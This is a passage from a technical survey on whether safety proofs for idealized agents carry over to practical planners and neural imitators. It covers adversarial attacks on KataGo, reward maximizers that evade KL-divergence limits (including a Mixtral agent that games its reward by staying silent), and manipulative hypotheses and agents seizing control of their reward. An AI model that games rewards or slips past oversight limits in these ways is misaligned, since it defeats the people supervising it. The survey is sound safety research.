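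The boxed agent is meant to ignore rewards from later episodes. Suppose it compares two plans using a faulty estimate that counts the next episode's reward at 90% of its value.

| | Helpful answer | Arrange for someone outside to alter the reward system |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Reward in the next episode | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Value if training stops at the episode's end | 0.90 | 0.70 |
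| Value if training crosses the boundary | 1.35 | 1.60 |

With the faulty estimate, the agent has a reason to act on the outside world even if its world-model is benign. The proof of eventual benignity doesn't exclude this, because it covers only the world-model, which doesn't include $v$. Tests could also easily miss the fault, because a planner that searches to the end of the episode doesn't use $v$. The agent would then behave as intended until somebody shortened the search to save time.

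In his exchange with Cohen, Hubinger expected Q-learning, which trains on its own estimates of later value, to be more prone to behaviour that looks beyond the episode than policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. But he thought such differences were fairly minor. The remedy is to set the value after the final step to zero during training. This is simple to describe, but it is harder to confirm that a network trained on many kinds of data has learned not to look beyond the episode.

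Cohen also noted that a Q-learner trains as if its single estimate of the next state's value were correct, so it doesn't learn to represent several views of what that state might be worth. This matters more for the pessimistic agent, because its safety depends on one world-model being able to assign a low value when the others assign high ones. A single estimate at the point where the search stops has already merged those values.

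### Missing the worst world-model

The pessimistic agent values a plan by its worst case over a set of world-models $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. If the set is large, a practical planner will examine only some of them. Call that smaller group $S$. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\min_{\nu\in S} V_\nu^\pi(h) \;\ge\; \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h),$$

because leaving models out of a minimum can never lower it. The planner can therefore overstate a plan's worst case by missing a model, but it can't understate it.

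Choosing the highest-rated plan then makes the error more likely to matter. Suppose an agent compares many plans, ten of which would cause a catastrophe. For each of the ten, the search has a 95% chance of finding the world-model that gives the plan a value of zero. If it misses that model, the plan looks better than all the safe ones. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, in which case the agent chooses a catastrophic plan. With a hundred such plans, the chance is 99.4%.

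The same mistake makes the agent less likely to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter's agent queries its mentor only when its own worst-case value is zero, or is lower than what the mentor might earn. A search error that inflates this value can therefore lead the agent to take a dangerous action without first making the query that might have prevented it.

Their theorem about unprecedented events depends on $\mu_E$, the copy of the true environment in which all rewards are zero after the event $E$. If the agent's next action would cause $E$, every imagined run in $\mu_E$ returns exactly zero, so one single-step run is enough and random noise doesn't matter. The difficulty is finding $\mu_E$. If its posterior weight is one in a million, there may be nearly a million models with more weight, and an efficient search would probably try those first.

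Underestimating the worst-case value is much less dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose the planner's estimate is never negative and never above the true worst-case value. Any action that causes $E$ has a true worst-case value of zero, so its estimate is also zero. As in the original proof, the agent then picks a plan with a positive estimate if there is one and queries otherwise. The safety bound still holds, although the agent may query far more often and may never match its mentor.

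Cohen and Hutter's own algorithm may already err on the low side. It is a variant of expectimax that takes a minimum over the world-models at every step. If the minimum can switch between models along the way, the result can't exceed the plan's value under any single model. But they offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent, and say only that tractable approximations "may preserve these results in practice". For shortened search, that depends on whether the approximation gives a guaranteed lower bound or just the lowest value found so far.

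### Whether imperfect search is the core problem

In a comment on Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that manipulation of imperfect search is the inner alignment problem, and that other apparent examples of the problem are different problems. He mainly meant the search over possible models during training, but the argument also applies to a search over plans.

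Wentworth starts with a character called Dr Nefarious, who wants to influence the world through other agents' predictions. Suppose we ask an accurate model what he will do. If the model answers correctly, he controls the answer and can manipulate us through it. If the answer doesn't depend on him, it is uninformative. We can avoid both problems only by not asking. Wentworth attributes the failure to our specification rather than to a hostile agent inside the model, because we can't even say what we would want the system to do.

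He then argues that a training objective has no meaning apart from the data and the prior. Swapping "true" and "false" in the scoring rule has exactly the same effect as swapping them in the labels, so it makes no sense to call one a bad objective and the other bad data. The specification therefore has to include the objective, the data and the prior. If we got the whole specification right, the best possible solution would be good by definition. The only remaining risk would be that the search fails to find that solution and something exploits the failure.

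On this view, the manipulative hypotheses in the universal prior show that we have specified the wrong prior. Wentworth and Cohen agree that a perfect search adds no danger of its own. They seem to disagree completely about where the problem lies, with one blaming search and the other prediction, but much of the difference is about what to call a bad prior.

Demski found the distinction useful but was mostly unpersuaded. He thought a problem could be a failure of both specification and inner alignment. He also questioned whether training is a search for a well-defined optimum. Developers want accuracy on future data, but they can't calculate it, so they optimize a substitute. They often stop early because a model that scores worse on the substitute may do better in use. If developers stop a search early on purpose, "imperfect search" doesn't neatly identify what went wrong.

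Wentworth replied that the two parts are not symmetrical, because we have to solve the specification problem in any case, and once we have, only exploitation of the search remains. Demski answered that getting the prior right is part of the specification, and that Christiano and Hubinger find their manipulators in the prior. We have to remove them however we classify the task. Another commenter objected that it is basically impossible to specify what we want so precisely that only good solutions score well, so the inner problem will always remain.

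Demski made the most useful suggestion for planning near the end of the exchange, proposing to treat imperfect search as a form of logical uncertainty. This is uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation. A planner that has examined a thousand futures out of $10^{40}$ is uncertain about which plan scores highest under its own model. It could respond as the pessimistic agent does to uncertainty about the world, by avoiding plans whose value it hasn't established. In the post itself, Demski also suggested studying planners that don't entirely trust their prior.

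Kosoy was fairly optimistic that an algorithm that acts only when plausible hypotheses agree could control manipulators that work through a system's normal inputs and outputs, including those that manipulate search. This depended on a sufficiently good prior. For a planner, the hypotheses would also have to cover its possible search errors. If the algorithm uses the same faulty planner for every hypothesis, they could all agree on the same bad plan.

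### Traps in chess and Go

Board games are a clean test of planning. The program knows the rules exactly, so a blunder can't come from a wrong model of what each move does.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) examined why UCT did so well at Go and so poorly at chess. Even with a high-quality formula for scoring positions, UCT played chess worse than a minimax search that looked only a few moves ahead, so its reliance on random games could not fully explain its weakness. The study attributes this to traps, in which a natural-looking move allows the opponent to force a win or a clear advantage within a few moves. Minimax finds the refutation because it checks every reply to that depth, whereas UCT averages over many replies, most of them harmless, and may hardly examine the one that matters. Softer traps, which give the opponent a clear advantage rather than a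 win, were pervasive even in games between grandmasters.

A worst-case calculation that misses the worst world-model fails in the same way. In both cases, one bad possibility among many good ones should determine the result, but a search that concentrates on what looks promising can overlook it.

More search doesn't always help either. In the 1980s, researchers found games in which minimax makes worse decisions the further it looks ahead, an effect called lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) constructed a family of artificial games, inspired by properties of real games such as chess, and found the same effect in UCT-style planning under a wide range of conditions. This is compatible with convergence, because a search that converges can still get worse for a long time before it gets better. A developer who sees a planner behave safely with a small search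 budget therefore can't assume that it will be at least as safe with a larger one.

The most striking failures came later, in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program. These opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it plays far better than any human, though they didn't play Go well in general. The main attack leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which it wrongly treats as safe until the opponent captures it. Human experts learned the attack and won without a computer's help. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested several defences, including training against such attacks and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defence.

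KataGo combines tree search with a neural network. Much of the problem seems to be that the network misjudges ring-shaped groups, and the search then fails to correct the error. Cohen and colleagues defended their idealized agent by comparing minimax with AlphaZero, and KataGo's weakness is an example of the gap between the two, since a practical program can lose a winning position to an opponent who knows where its evaluation fails.

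These experiments show that planners make exploitable errors, but they don't show hypotheses manipulating a planner. The chess traps are features of the game, and the Go attacks came from outside opponents who could play against a fixed program many times. Nothing inside KataGo was predicting well in order to mislead it later. To exploit a planner's search from within, a hypothesis would have to represent how that search works and also predict well enough to keep its weight. The context trees in MC-AIXI-CTW can't do this, but a large neural world-model might. The games do show that Cohen's claim about perfect planners doesn't extend to approximate ones, since a program with an exact model of its world can still choose a plan that is a blunder according to that model.

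## Whether neural imitators and world models behave like the Bayesian ideal

KataGo is given the rules of Go, but most systems have to learn a model of their world, or of their mentor, from data, and that model is now usually a neural network. The proofs by Cohen, Hutter and their co-authors assume exact Bayesian predictions, so their relevance to these systems depends on how closely a trained network approximates those predictions. Safety also depends on how the predictions are used, because a reward maximizer can misuse even a perfect Bayesian imitator.

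### Training networks to predict like a mixture

A network can learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture without having Bayes' rule programmed into it. The trainers pick a program at random, let it generate a sequence, and train the network to predict each symbol from the ones before it. They repeat this millions of times with other programs. The network receives only the sequence, so it has to infer which program generated it.

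The usual training score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the symbol that came. Let $\xi$ be the Bayesian mixture in which each program's prior weight is how often the trainers pick it, and let $\rho$ stand for the network's predictions. The expected losses $L$ then differ by

$$L(\rho)-L(\xi)=D(\xi\,\|\,\rho),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. This is never negative, so no predictor has a lower expected loss than the mixture, and a network that reached the minimum would make the mixture's predictions. Kosoy's synthetic worlds use the same idea, with a different reward and an option to abstain.

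In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with five types of network, each in three sizes. They trained each network on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols.

| Source of the sequences | Standard of comparison | Result on new sequences of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Random suffix trees, like the hypotheses of MC-AIXI-CTW | Context tree weighting, the exact Bayesian average | The largest Transformer matches it, and the largest LSTM comes close |
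| Fifteen tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The correct answers | The largest Transformer does best by a clear margin |
| Random programs for a universal machine | An upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss | All the networks beat the limit |

(An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward.)

The suffix trees give the strongest evidence, because context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for them. Grau-Moya and colleagues plotted the predictions of context tree weighting and the Transformer for the same sequence, and the two curves overlapped.

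Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for the universal machine, so the comparison there is much weaker. The ideal predictor's total loss on a sequence is at most about the length in bits of any program that prints it. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore removed redundant instructions from the program behind each sequence and used the shortened program to calculate an upper limit on the ideal loss. The networks' loss was below this limit, even though they didn't see the programs. But if a thousand equally short programs print the same sequence, the limit is about 10 bits too high, so beating it doesn't show how close a network is to the ideal.

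The programs also ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, too little to simulate the civilizations in Christiano's argument. Even a perfect match with this mixture would therefore provide no evidence about them.

On data from suffix trees, the networks stopped matching the Bayesian ideal soon after the training length of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs performed best. Training on 256 symbols does not directly constrain what a network predicts after that. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff's predictor is. Putnam's argument implies that no computable predictor can be. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that for any computable predictor, there is another that takes only about as long to compute and beats it by an unbounded margin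 on some data.

Later work has mostly tested whether this kind of training helps with natural data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), a Transformer trained only on the output of random computations could partly predict six simple data sets it had never seen, and further training on real data then went faster. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues had one network propose programs while another learned to predict their output. The second network's loss on natural data changed predictably with the amount of computation. These results suggest that networks learn something general from random programs, but loss on natural text or images doesn't measure how far a network's predictions are from a Bayesian posterior.

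### Where networks match the exact posterior

Small artificial tasks with a known posterior allow a direct measurement of how closely a network matches the Bayesian ideal. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal et al., 2025) used tasks of this kind that a network provably could not solve by memorizing. Some required the network to eliminate hypotheses, and others required it to track a changing hidden state. Small Transformers reproduced the posterior to within a thousandth or even a ten-thousandth of a bit. Simpler networks of the same capacity, without attention, had errors orders of magnitude larger. How well a network matches the posterior therefore depends heavily on its architecture, even when the training objective is the same.

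Other experiments also suggest that Transformers can behave like the Bayesian ideal. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a Transformer learned to predict numbers from examples produced by one of several families of formulas, with no label identifying the family. Its errors closely followed those of the exact Bayesian mixture, including in a harder version with three families. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) predicted a Transformer's outputs almost perfectly with a Bayesian model. This is weaker evidence because the researchers fitted the Bayesian model's free parameters to the Transformer's outputs.

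Networks can behave differently from the Bayesian ideal on tasks outside the range used in training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained Transformers on tasks from one region of a sphere and tested them on tasks from the rest of it. The Transformers did better than the optimal Bayesian estimator for the training tasks, which gives no weight to tasks outside the region and so can at best choose the nearest task inside it. They did better because they had not fit that estimator exactly. A proof about the exact posterior doesn't cover a network that departs from it in new situations, whether the departure helps or hurts performance.

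Large language models also fail a simple test of Bayesian consistency. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian can't expect its own forecast to drift. For example, a predictor might give heads a probability of 0.70, and plan to move to 0.76 after heads and 0.56 after tails. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by the predictor's own probabilities, is

$$0.70\times0.76+0.30\times0.56=0.70.$$

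In their review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) report that Falck and colleagues found that leading models systematically violate this condition. The review defends the Bayesian account by arguing that it applies only to a network that can represent the mixture and has trained all the way to the minimum. This is a fair defence of the theory, but no large model meets those conditions exactly, and Cohen's proofs use exact posterior weights.

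### A small average error can hide a large one

A network could also pass all these tests and still be badly wrong in a rare situation. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how wrong it could be by adding up the squared errors in all the predictions for a sequence. Let $\eta$ be the network's excess loss in bits, the $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ above, and let $w$ be the prior weight of some environment.

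| | Extra error from using the network in place of the exact mixture |
|---|---|
| Averaged over environments, by prior weight | At most $0.69\,\eta$ |
| In one environment of weight $w$ | Up to the order of $\eta/w$ |

A numerical example shows how the second figure can be reached. Suppose a deterministic environment's sequence begins with a pattern to which the mixture gives a probability $q$ of one in a million. The network's predictions match the mixture's, except that its next $N$ predictions along the sequence after this pattern are 50/50. Each of these adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the pattern occurs, so the excess loss is at most $qN$. With $\eta=0.01$, $N$ can be 10,000. In this environment, each of the 10,000 predictions adds a squared error of one half, for a total of 5,000. If the environment's weight is also about one in a million, the exact mixture's total squared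 error there is at most 14.

For a universal prior, $\eta/w$ grows in proportion to $2^{K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the environment. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many environments suffer an error of this order for some network within the permitted loss. (They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, and say that they checked and revised them all.)

A network could manipulate with a much smaller average error than this. One decisive false prediction may be enough, such as giving the true next symbol a probability of one in a million when the exact mixture gives it a probability near one. That error adds about 20 bits of loss. If the network makes it only after a signal with a probability of one in a billion, its average loss rises by 0.00000002 bits. The factors of RSA-2048, which Hubinger suggested as a signal, are far less likely than that under any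 prior that doesn't already encode them. Even an average error of a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction, as in the best results of Agarwal and colleagues, would allow one 20-bit error in every 200,000 predictions.

Li and Teng show that such a network is compatible with a low loss, not that it is likely, and training might never produce one. Their average-case result may explain why networks do so well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks. But it also means that a developer can't infer from a low training loss that a network will behave reliably in rare situations.

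Developers can make an important situation less rare. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training sequences comes from a chosen family of tasks, the bound on the average extra error for that family is of the order of

$$\log\frac{1}{\lambda}+\frac{\eta}{\lambda},$$

however rare the family was before. With $\lambda$ at a tenth, the loss counts ten times over instead of a million times. But the developers have to know which situations to add, and a manipulator would choose one they hadn't thought of.

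### A reward maximizer within a KL limit

Even if a network imitated its mentor exactly as an ideal Bayesian would, its safety would depend on how it was trained afterwards. Developers of language models usually start with a network that predicts human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original network in KL divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the agent from doing anything that the people who wrote the text would be very unlikely to do. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2024 that a limit on KL divergence gives little protection if the original network is a Bayesian imitator.

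One problem is that KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Training makes the mentor's divergence from the imitator small, and the limit keeps the agent's divergence from the imitator small. Together, these don't guarantee that the agent's divergence from the mentor is small, which safety requires. Suppose the mentor never presses a certain button and the imitator gives that action a probability of 1%. The mentor's divergence from the imitator can then be only 0.01 nats. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the mentor because it presses the button 1% of the time.

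Theorem 1 makes the problem much worse. Let $E$ be a kind of event that has never happened before, and suppose it happens now. Let $U$ be the agent's objective, $h$ the history so far and $v$ any value below the best that the agent could achieve. Then some policy $\pi$ achieves more than $v$, and its total divergence from the Bayesian imitator $\xi$ over the rest of the agent's life, in bits, is less than

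$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K\bigl(v\,\xi(h)\bigr)+d.$$

Here $K$ is again the length of the shortest program, and $d$ is a small constant for the planner's code. The third term is needed because the planner's search requires a target to determine when it can stop. One can often choose $v$ to make this number simple. The proof constructs the policy as follows.

1. Take any program that might describe the mentor. Write a copy that behaves in the same way until $E$ happens, and from then on searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows it.
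2. The copy is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
3. Until $E$ happens, the two make identical predictions. However much data the imitator has seen, the ratio of their weights is still the same.
4. Every program has such a copy, so together the copies hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior weight when $E$ happens. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it.
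5. An agent that follows the near-optimal policy diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits in total.

If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, a budget of 70 nats lets the agent pursue its reward almost without restriction for as long as it runs, even if the mentor would never act that way.

The copies are manipulative hypotheses, since they predict well until $E$ and then predict actions that serve a goal. They keep their weight for the same reason as $\mu_E$, the false model that protects the pessimistic agent from causing unprecedented events. An imitator that only sampled its actions would follow the copies with probability about $2^{-100}$, which is too low to be dangerous, but a reward maximizer searches for exactly the actions they predict and makes those actions almost certain.

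### Why more data barely helps

The bound doesn't depend on how long the imitator observed its mentor. More data can help only if the simple events have already occurred, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It grows this slowly because reaching a particular step number is itself an event, and even a large number can have a short description. For example, the next power of two after a million steps is $2^{20}$, and after a trillion steps it is $2^{40}$, but describing 40 takes only about one bit more than describing 20.

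The simplest event may be extremely far in the future, but the agent can use any simple event that comes sooner. Imitating uses none of its budget, so the agent can behave exactly like the imitator and save the budget until the event, provided that its objective doesn't require it to act sooner. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

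The paper also considers computable approximations of the Bayesian imitator. As the approximation improves and the agent has more time to plan, the limit on the agent becomes as weak as in the ideal case. An approximation can therefore become less safe as it gets closer to the ideal.

The result holds only if the set of hypotheses contains the altered copies, which a small set may not. Context trees, for instance, cannot represent a planner that starts work after $E$. The theorem also shows only that a high-reward policy fits within the limit, not that such a policy would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues support that further claim with earlier arguments that an agent can secure near-maximal reward permanently only by taking control of how people provide it.

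Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference in the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, would make the problem worse. An agent with a total variation limit of 1% could move 1% of its probability to an action that its mentor would never take. The KL limit at least rules that out if the agent can compare itself with the true mentor.

### An experiment with a language model

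Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and the original Mixtral model wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, another network scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

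The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, measured against the original Mixtral model. Cohen and colleagues built the limit into the network because they found a constant penalty per token hard to tune. The agent either ignored the penalty once it found a good strategy or never learned one. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

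With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which the scoring network treated as neutral and scored 0.5. Empty messages also take few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one episode, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the budget was used at the start. Once the transcript showed a pattern of empty messages, the original model also gave further empty messages a high probability, so staying silent used very little more. 10 nats were too few for complete silence, but the teacher used nearly all of them to move towards it.

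Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the original model | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against the original model | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

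The agent that had moved further from the original model lost every comparison by a wide margin. The effect didn't weaken in longer conversations. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length to 512 tokens and kept the budget the same, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should consider the total divergence over a conversation, since the average per token can look harmless. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token, but it is enough for an agent to always do something that the original model would do only once in 485 million conversations.

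A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues guess that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student's remarks. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from human behaviour than from that of the model imitating humans, as the theory predicts.

The experiment leaves one step of the argument untested, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Theorem 1 relies on near-optimal policies being simple because "do whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction. Silence, by contrast, is simple whatever the reward. The runs therefore support the claim that an imitator won't rule out simple behaviour its mentor would never show, and that an agent can exploit this. They don't show that an agent could adopt a complicated plan, such as taking control of its reward, while staying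 equally close to the imitator. With six usable runs, one starting transcript and a base model that isn't explicitly Bayesian, they are best read as showing that the effect can occur.

### When the ideal is the wrong one

The pessimistic imitator avoids the problem because it uses a minimum where the Bayesian imitator uses an average. The copies in the proof of Theorem 1 add a little probability to actions that the mentor would never take, which raises an average but can't raise a minimum. So as long as the mentor's policy is in the top set, an agent's KL divergence from the mentor never exceeds its KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator (Theorem 4 in the same paper).

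The table shows what happens when the Bayesian imitator gives a probability of one in a million to an action that the mentor would never take.

| How the agent chooses | Highest probability of the action |
|---|---|
| It samples from the Bayesian imitator | One in a million |
| It maximizes reward within 20 nats of the Bayesian imitator | 1 (the cost is 13.8 nats) |
| It maximizes reward within 20 nats of the pessimistic imitator | 0 |

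A Bayesian imitator that is almost perfectly safe in one use can be useless for restraining an agent with a goal. Approximating the ideal more closely helps only if the ideal is safe for the use in question. A worse predictor could even be a better safeguard against such an agent. A network that wrongly ruled out everything its mentor had never done would predict poorly in new situations, but it would leave the agent much less to exploit. Cohen and colleagues advise against striving for ideal Bayesian imitation when the imitator is used to restrain an agent with a goal.

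The pessimistic version also has drawbacks. If the models in the top set give conflicting predictions about everything, no policy may fit within the budget, so the agent must be able to decline to act and query the mentor. Staying close to a human limits how far the agent can surpass one. Cohen and colleagues could not test the pessimistic imitator on a language model because they had no tractable approximation of it, and they hoped their result would persuade industry to develop one.

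### How planners exploit a learned world-model

A planner can exploit errors in a model of the world in much the same way as errors in a model of its mentor. Cohen and colleagues cite examples from 2017 and 2019 of agents that earned high reward in a simulation by exploiting its errors, with policies that would have earned little in reality. They also discuss a 2023 study of errors in the reward, in which Gao and colleagues built a "real" reward and a simpler substitute that agreed with it on ordinary behaviour, then trained agents on the substitute. As an agent moved away from its original policy, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly following an upside-down parabola. The silent teacher similarly exploited a network's scores for empty text.

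*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) explains why planning makes a world model's prediction errors more likely to matter. The model learns from the actions in its training data, and its training loss doesn't constrain its predictions for actions nobody tried. A planner compares all the actions, so if the model is too optimistic about an untried one, the planner is likely to choose it.

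How wrong the predicted value of a plan can be depends on how well the data cover it. For total rewards between 0 and 1, Suwandi bounds the error by

$$\delta(c)+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}},$$

where $\eta$ is again the excess loss in bits, and $\delta(c)$ is the probability that the plan enters a branch which it reaches more than $c$ times as often as the data did. Here is the bound for $\eta=0.0001$ and three plans.

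| Plan | Bound on the error in its value |
|---|---|
| Never visits anything more often than the data did ($c=1$) | 0.006 |
| Visits some branches up to 100 times as often ($c=100$) | 0.059 |
| Always enters a branch that the data never reached | 1 (no guarantee) |

Suwandi proves that neither term can be removed. A plan can have a small chance of reaching unfamiliar situations without losing the whole guarantee. However, a planner chooses its plan after the model has finished training, and the training loss does not keep that plan within familiar situations.

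The effects of rare actions and rare environments can also multiply. If an environment has a prior weight of one in a thousand, and the plan takes an action a thousand times as often as the data did, the worst-case prediction error can grow by a factor of a million. This happens only if the agent can already tell from its observations which environment it is in. Before then, experience from more common environments with the same history is just as relevant, so the environment's rarity does not increase the error further.

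Suwandi applies this to agents that hand control to a mentor when a calculated value crosses a threshold. With a sufficiently cautious threshold, an approximate agent makes every query that the ideal agent would make. But Suwandi also gives a counterexample showing that querying at the same times as the ideal agent doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids a particular event in every environment. For the pessimistic agent, this suggests that checking whether an approximation asks for help at the right times is not a sufficient test.

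All of these bounds assume a known limit on the excess loss over the whole distribution of training data. Suwandi notes that neither a measured training loss nor a good score on unrelated text establishes such a limit. Developers would therefore need to establish it separately to apply the theorems.

### Goal-directed processes inside predictors

In these examples, only the planner has a goal, and the world-model merely contains mistakes. Hubinger and Christiano worry about a process inside the model that has a goal and predicts well in order to achieve it. Researchers have found some of the parts such a process would need.

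Genewein and colleagues describe work by von Oswald and colleagues, who found procedures resembling advanced forms of gradient descent inside Transformers trained to predict numbers from examples. These procedures improve the prediction step by step while the network's parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this mesa-optimization, the same term Hubinger uses for his concern. But these procedures reduce the error on the examples they are given, which is what training rewards, and their objective does not include what people do with the answer.

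Another experiment in the review produced behavior closer to pursuing a goal. Laskin and colleagues trained a Transformer to predict the histories of agents that were learning to earn reward over many episodes. The Transformer then learned new tasks in the same way, earning more reward from one episode to the next without any change to its parameters. It was trained only to make accurate predictions, but it acquired a reward-seeking process because the agents in its data sought reward. This supports Demski's point that an accurate model of a world with goal-directed agents has to represent how they pursue their goals.

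The reward-seeking in that experiment was an accurate prediction of what such an agent would do, and it served the training objective. A manipulative process would also have to represent its own position as a predictor, expect its outputs to affect something it values, and give a false prediction for that reason. Researchers trying to detect such a process by its behaviour would have to find the situations in which it deviates, which can be too rare to affect the training loss, as in Li and Teng's construction. Looking inside the network, as von Oswald and colleagues did, avoids that difficulty. But researchers would then have to distinguish a planner that the network is modelling from one that controls its predictions, and in Laskin's Transformer the same computation does both.

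## The view that limited learners need proofs of their own

One can also start from the limits of real learners, choose assumptions they might satisfy, and prove new results from those, instead of asking how much of an ideal agent's guarantee a practical system keeps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) take this approach in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their reason is that a Bayesian learner needs both a prior that contains the true world-model, or something close to it, and a world simple enough for the learner to calculate its posterior. A finite list of possible worlds satisfies both conditions, but they consider such a list unrealistic in many settings.

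### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Their learner has no world-model. At each step it sees a situation, described by $n$ numbers, and either acts or queries a mentor who follows a fixed policy. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these probabilities over all $T$ steps, though it never observes them. The learner should do nearly as well as the mentor while querying less and less often.

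Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section. A wrong action carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section and no risk at its edges. A learner that has queried the mentor in only a few sections must guess in the rest. Over a million steps, guessing wrong half the time reduces its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about one in 270,000, although the mentor would never fail.

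To exclude such cases, they require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations on which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. The class "low below some threshold, high above it" has dimension 1, because no threshold gives "high" for the smaller of two numbers and "low" for the larger. The coin-toss policies have dimension 10,000. The impossibility proof uses more and more sections as the run gets longer, so no class of finite dimension contains all the policies it needs. The class of all computable policies has infinite dimension too. The situations must also be reasonably spread out, so that no region comes up more than $1/\sigma$ times as often as it would under some fixed distribution. (If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the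 number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case.)

They also assume local generalization, which means that whatever the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe as the right action in a similar one:

$$\bigl|\mu(s,m(s))-\mu(s,m(s'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, $m(s)$ is the mentor's action in situation $s$, and $L$ is a constant that the learner doesn't have to know. The coin-toss example satisfies this condition with $L=1$, because the risk of a wrong action rises only gradually from the edge of a section. Local generalization is therefore not enough without the limit on the class. Both are needed, because a single wrong action could be fatal without local generalization.

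Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a concrete version for two actions.

1. Choose a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class closely, and give them equal weights.
2. At each step, draw a proposed action at random, in proportion to the weight of the policies that favour it.
3. If the learner has no record of the mentor taking that action within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the present situation, query the mentor, do what the mentor does and record it. Otherwise take the proposed action.
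4. Whatever happens in step 3, also query with probability $k/T$ in order to learn, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor.

Step 3 limits the cost of a wrong action to $L\varepsilon$. Step 4 limits the expected number of wrong actions to the order of $(T/k)(d\log k+1/\sigma)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Multiplying the two, with suitable choices of $k$ and $\varepsilon$, gives a total extra risk of the order of

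$$L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}\Bigl(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\Bigr).$$

This total goes to zero as $T$ grows, even though it sums risks over more steps, because $T$ is the planned length of the run. A learner with a longer planned run uses a smaller $\varepsilon$ from the start, so each of its mistakes adds less to the total.

The share of steps with a query also falls at the rate $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which is very slow when a situation takes many numbers to describe. The following figures ignore constant factors.

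| Numbers that describe a situation | Share of queries in a run of a million steps | Length of run needed for 1% queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ steps |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ steps |
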